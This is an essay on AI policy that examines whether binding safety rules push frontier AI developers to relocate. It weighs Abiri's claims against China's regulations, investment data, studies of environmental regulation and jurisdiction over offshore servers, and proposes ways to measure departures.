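The example has limits, several of them clear from Abiri's own account. Beijing softened the measures before adopting them, dropping a general licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that developers could not realistically have met. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. The rules also cover only products for the public and largely concern content, so they are quite different from a duty to test a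 model for dangerous abilities. And Chinese developers may have stayed because leaving is difficult, as Manus discovered. China's experience shows that rapid progress is possible under binding rules, but it doesn't show how a particular American or European law would affect developers.

Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. The article's own figures don't help here. The United States attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 and China $9.3 billion, a ratio of

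109 ÷ 9.3 ≈ 12 to 1.

Many things besides regulation explain that difference, but it is hard to read as a preference for strict rules.

Threats and warnings can stop a rule even if no developer ever leaves. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies cited the race for innovation to press California's governor into vetoing a safety bill in 2024. After the veto, no developer had to decide whether to leave because of the bill. Departures may therefore look rare partly because governments abandon the rules most likely to cause them. Their apparent rarity doesn't prove that governments could safely adopt any rule, however strict.

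### The missing test, and the nearest substitute

A direct test would be a frontier developer leaving California, New York, Illinois or the EU because of a safety law there. None of these cases qualifies, because Manus doesn't train frontier models, Apple and Meta held back products without moving, and OpenAI stayed in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues name no such company either. Their AI examples are withheld products, lobbying and the incentive to train elsewhere. But they wrote in 2025, before the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, so the lack of an example in their work is weak evidence of how developers will respond now.

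Economists have much better evidence on how environmental rules affect factories. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded in a 2017 review, which Abiri cites, that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt companies to invent cleaner technology. If AI developers behave like manufacturers, most will comply rather than leave.

Findings about factories may not apply to AI developers. The "generally small" effect is an average over many factories, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a single departure could matter more than the average. A developer that moves abroad can also keep serving customers in its home country over the internet, whereas a steel mill would have to ship its steel back through customs. Governments may also compete harder for an AI laboratory than for a mill. Anthropic said in a 2025 submission that authoritarian regimes were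 "already actively courting American AI companies".

In one respect, AI developers have less to gain from moving than polluters do. Pollution rules usually apply to the plant, so a company can escape them by moving the plant, but a developer that moves abroad must still follow a law that covers anyone selling in the country. On balance, the environmental evidence gives reason to doubt that developers would leave in large numbers, but it doesn't rule out the loss of one important company.

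### At sea and in orbit

Putting servers on a ship or a satellite gives a developer little room to avoid national law altogether. With few exceptions, a ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and within 12 nautical miles of a coast it is also in the coastal state's territory. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

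The owner could register the vessel in a lenient country, as many shipowners do with Panama or Liberia. This would be ordinary regulatory arbitrage with higher engineering costs, and the company's staff, customers and bank would still be on land.

### Counting departures

Waiting to see whether anyone leaves is a poor test because there are so few developers. Suppose a law covers ten of them and gives each a 5% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all ten are still there after two years is

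0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If no developer left for two years, that would be weak evidence that the law was harmless. A single departure wouldn't be strong evidence of harm either, since companies also move for electricity, tax or investors.

Researchers could learn more from smaller decisions, which are more numerous. They could record where each developer advertises research jobs, where it trains each model and when it releases each product in each country, starting at least a year before a law takes effect. They could then compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations. If the law drives work away, developers above the threshold should shift more of their hiring and training abroad than those below it. The EU already requires technical documentation from the developers above its threshold, and adding the location of each training run would take very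 little work.

Delays in launching AI products should also be compared with delays for other software. If a company launches its AI features in Europe five months late and its ordinary software there two months late, regulation explains at most three months of the AI delay.

A public register of companies' threats to leave would be the cheapest measure. Each entry would give the date, the rule the company objected to and what the company had done two years later, beginning with OpenAI's warning of May 2023. The register would miss companies that were founded abroad from the start, so researchers could also track engineers who leave the strict country's large laboratories to start companies, and record where they register them.
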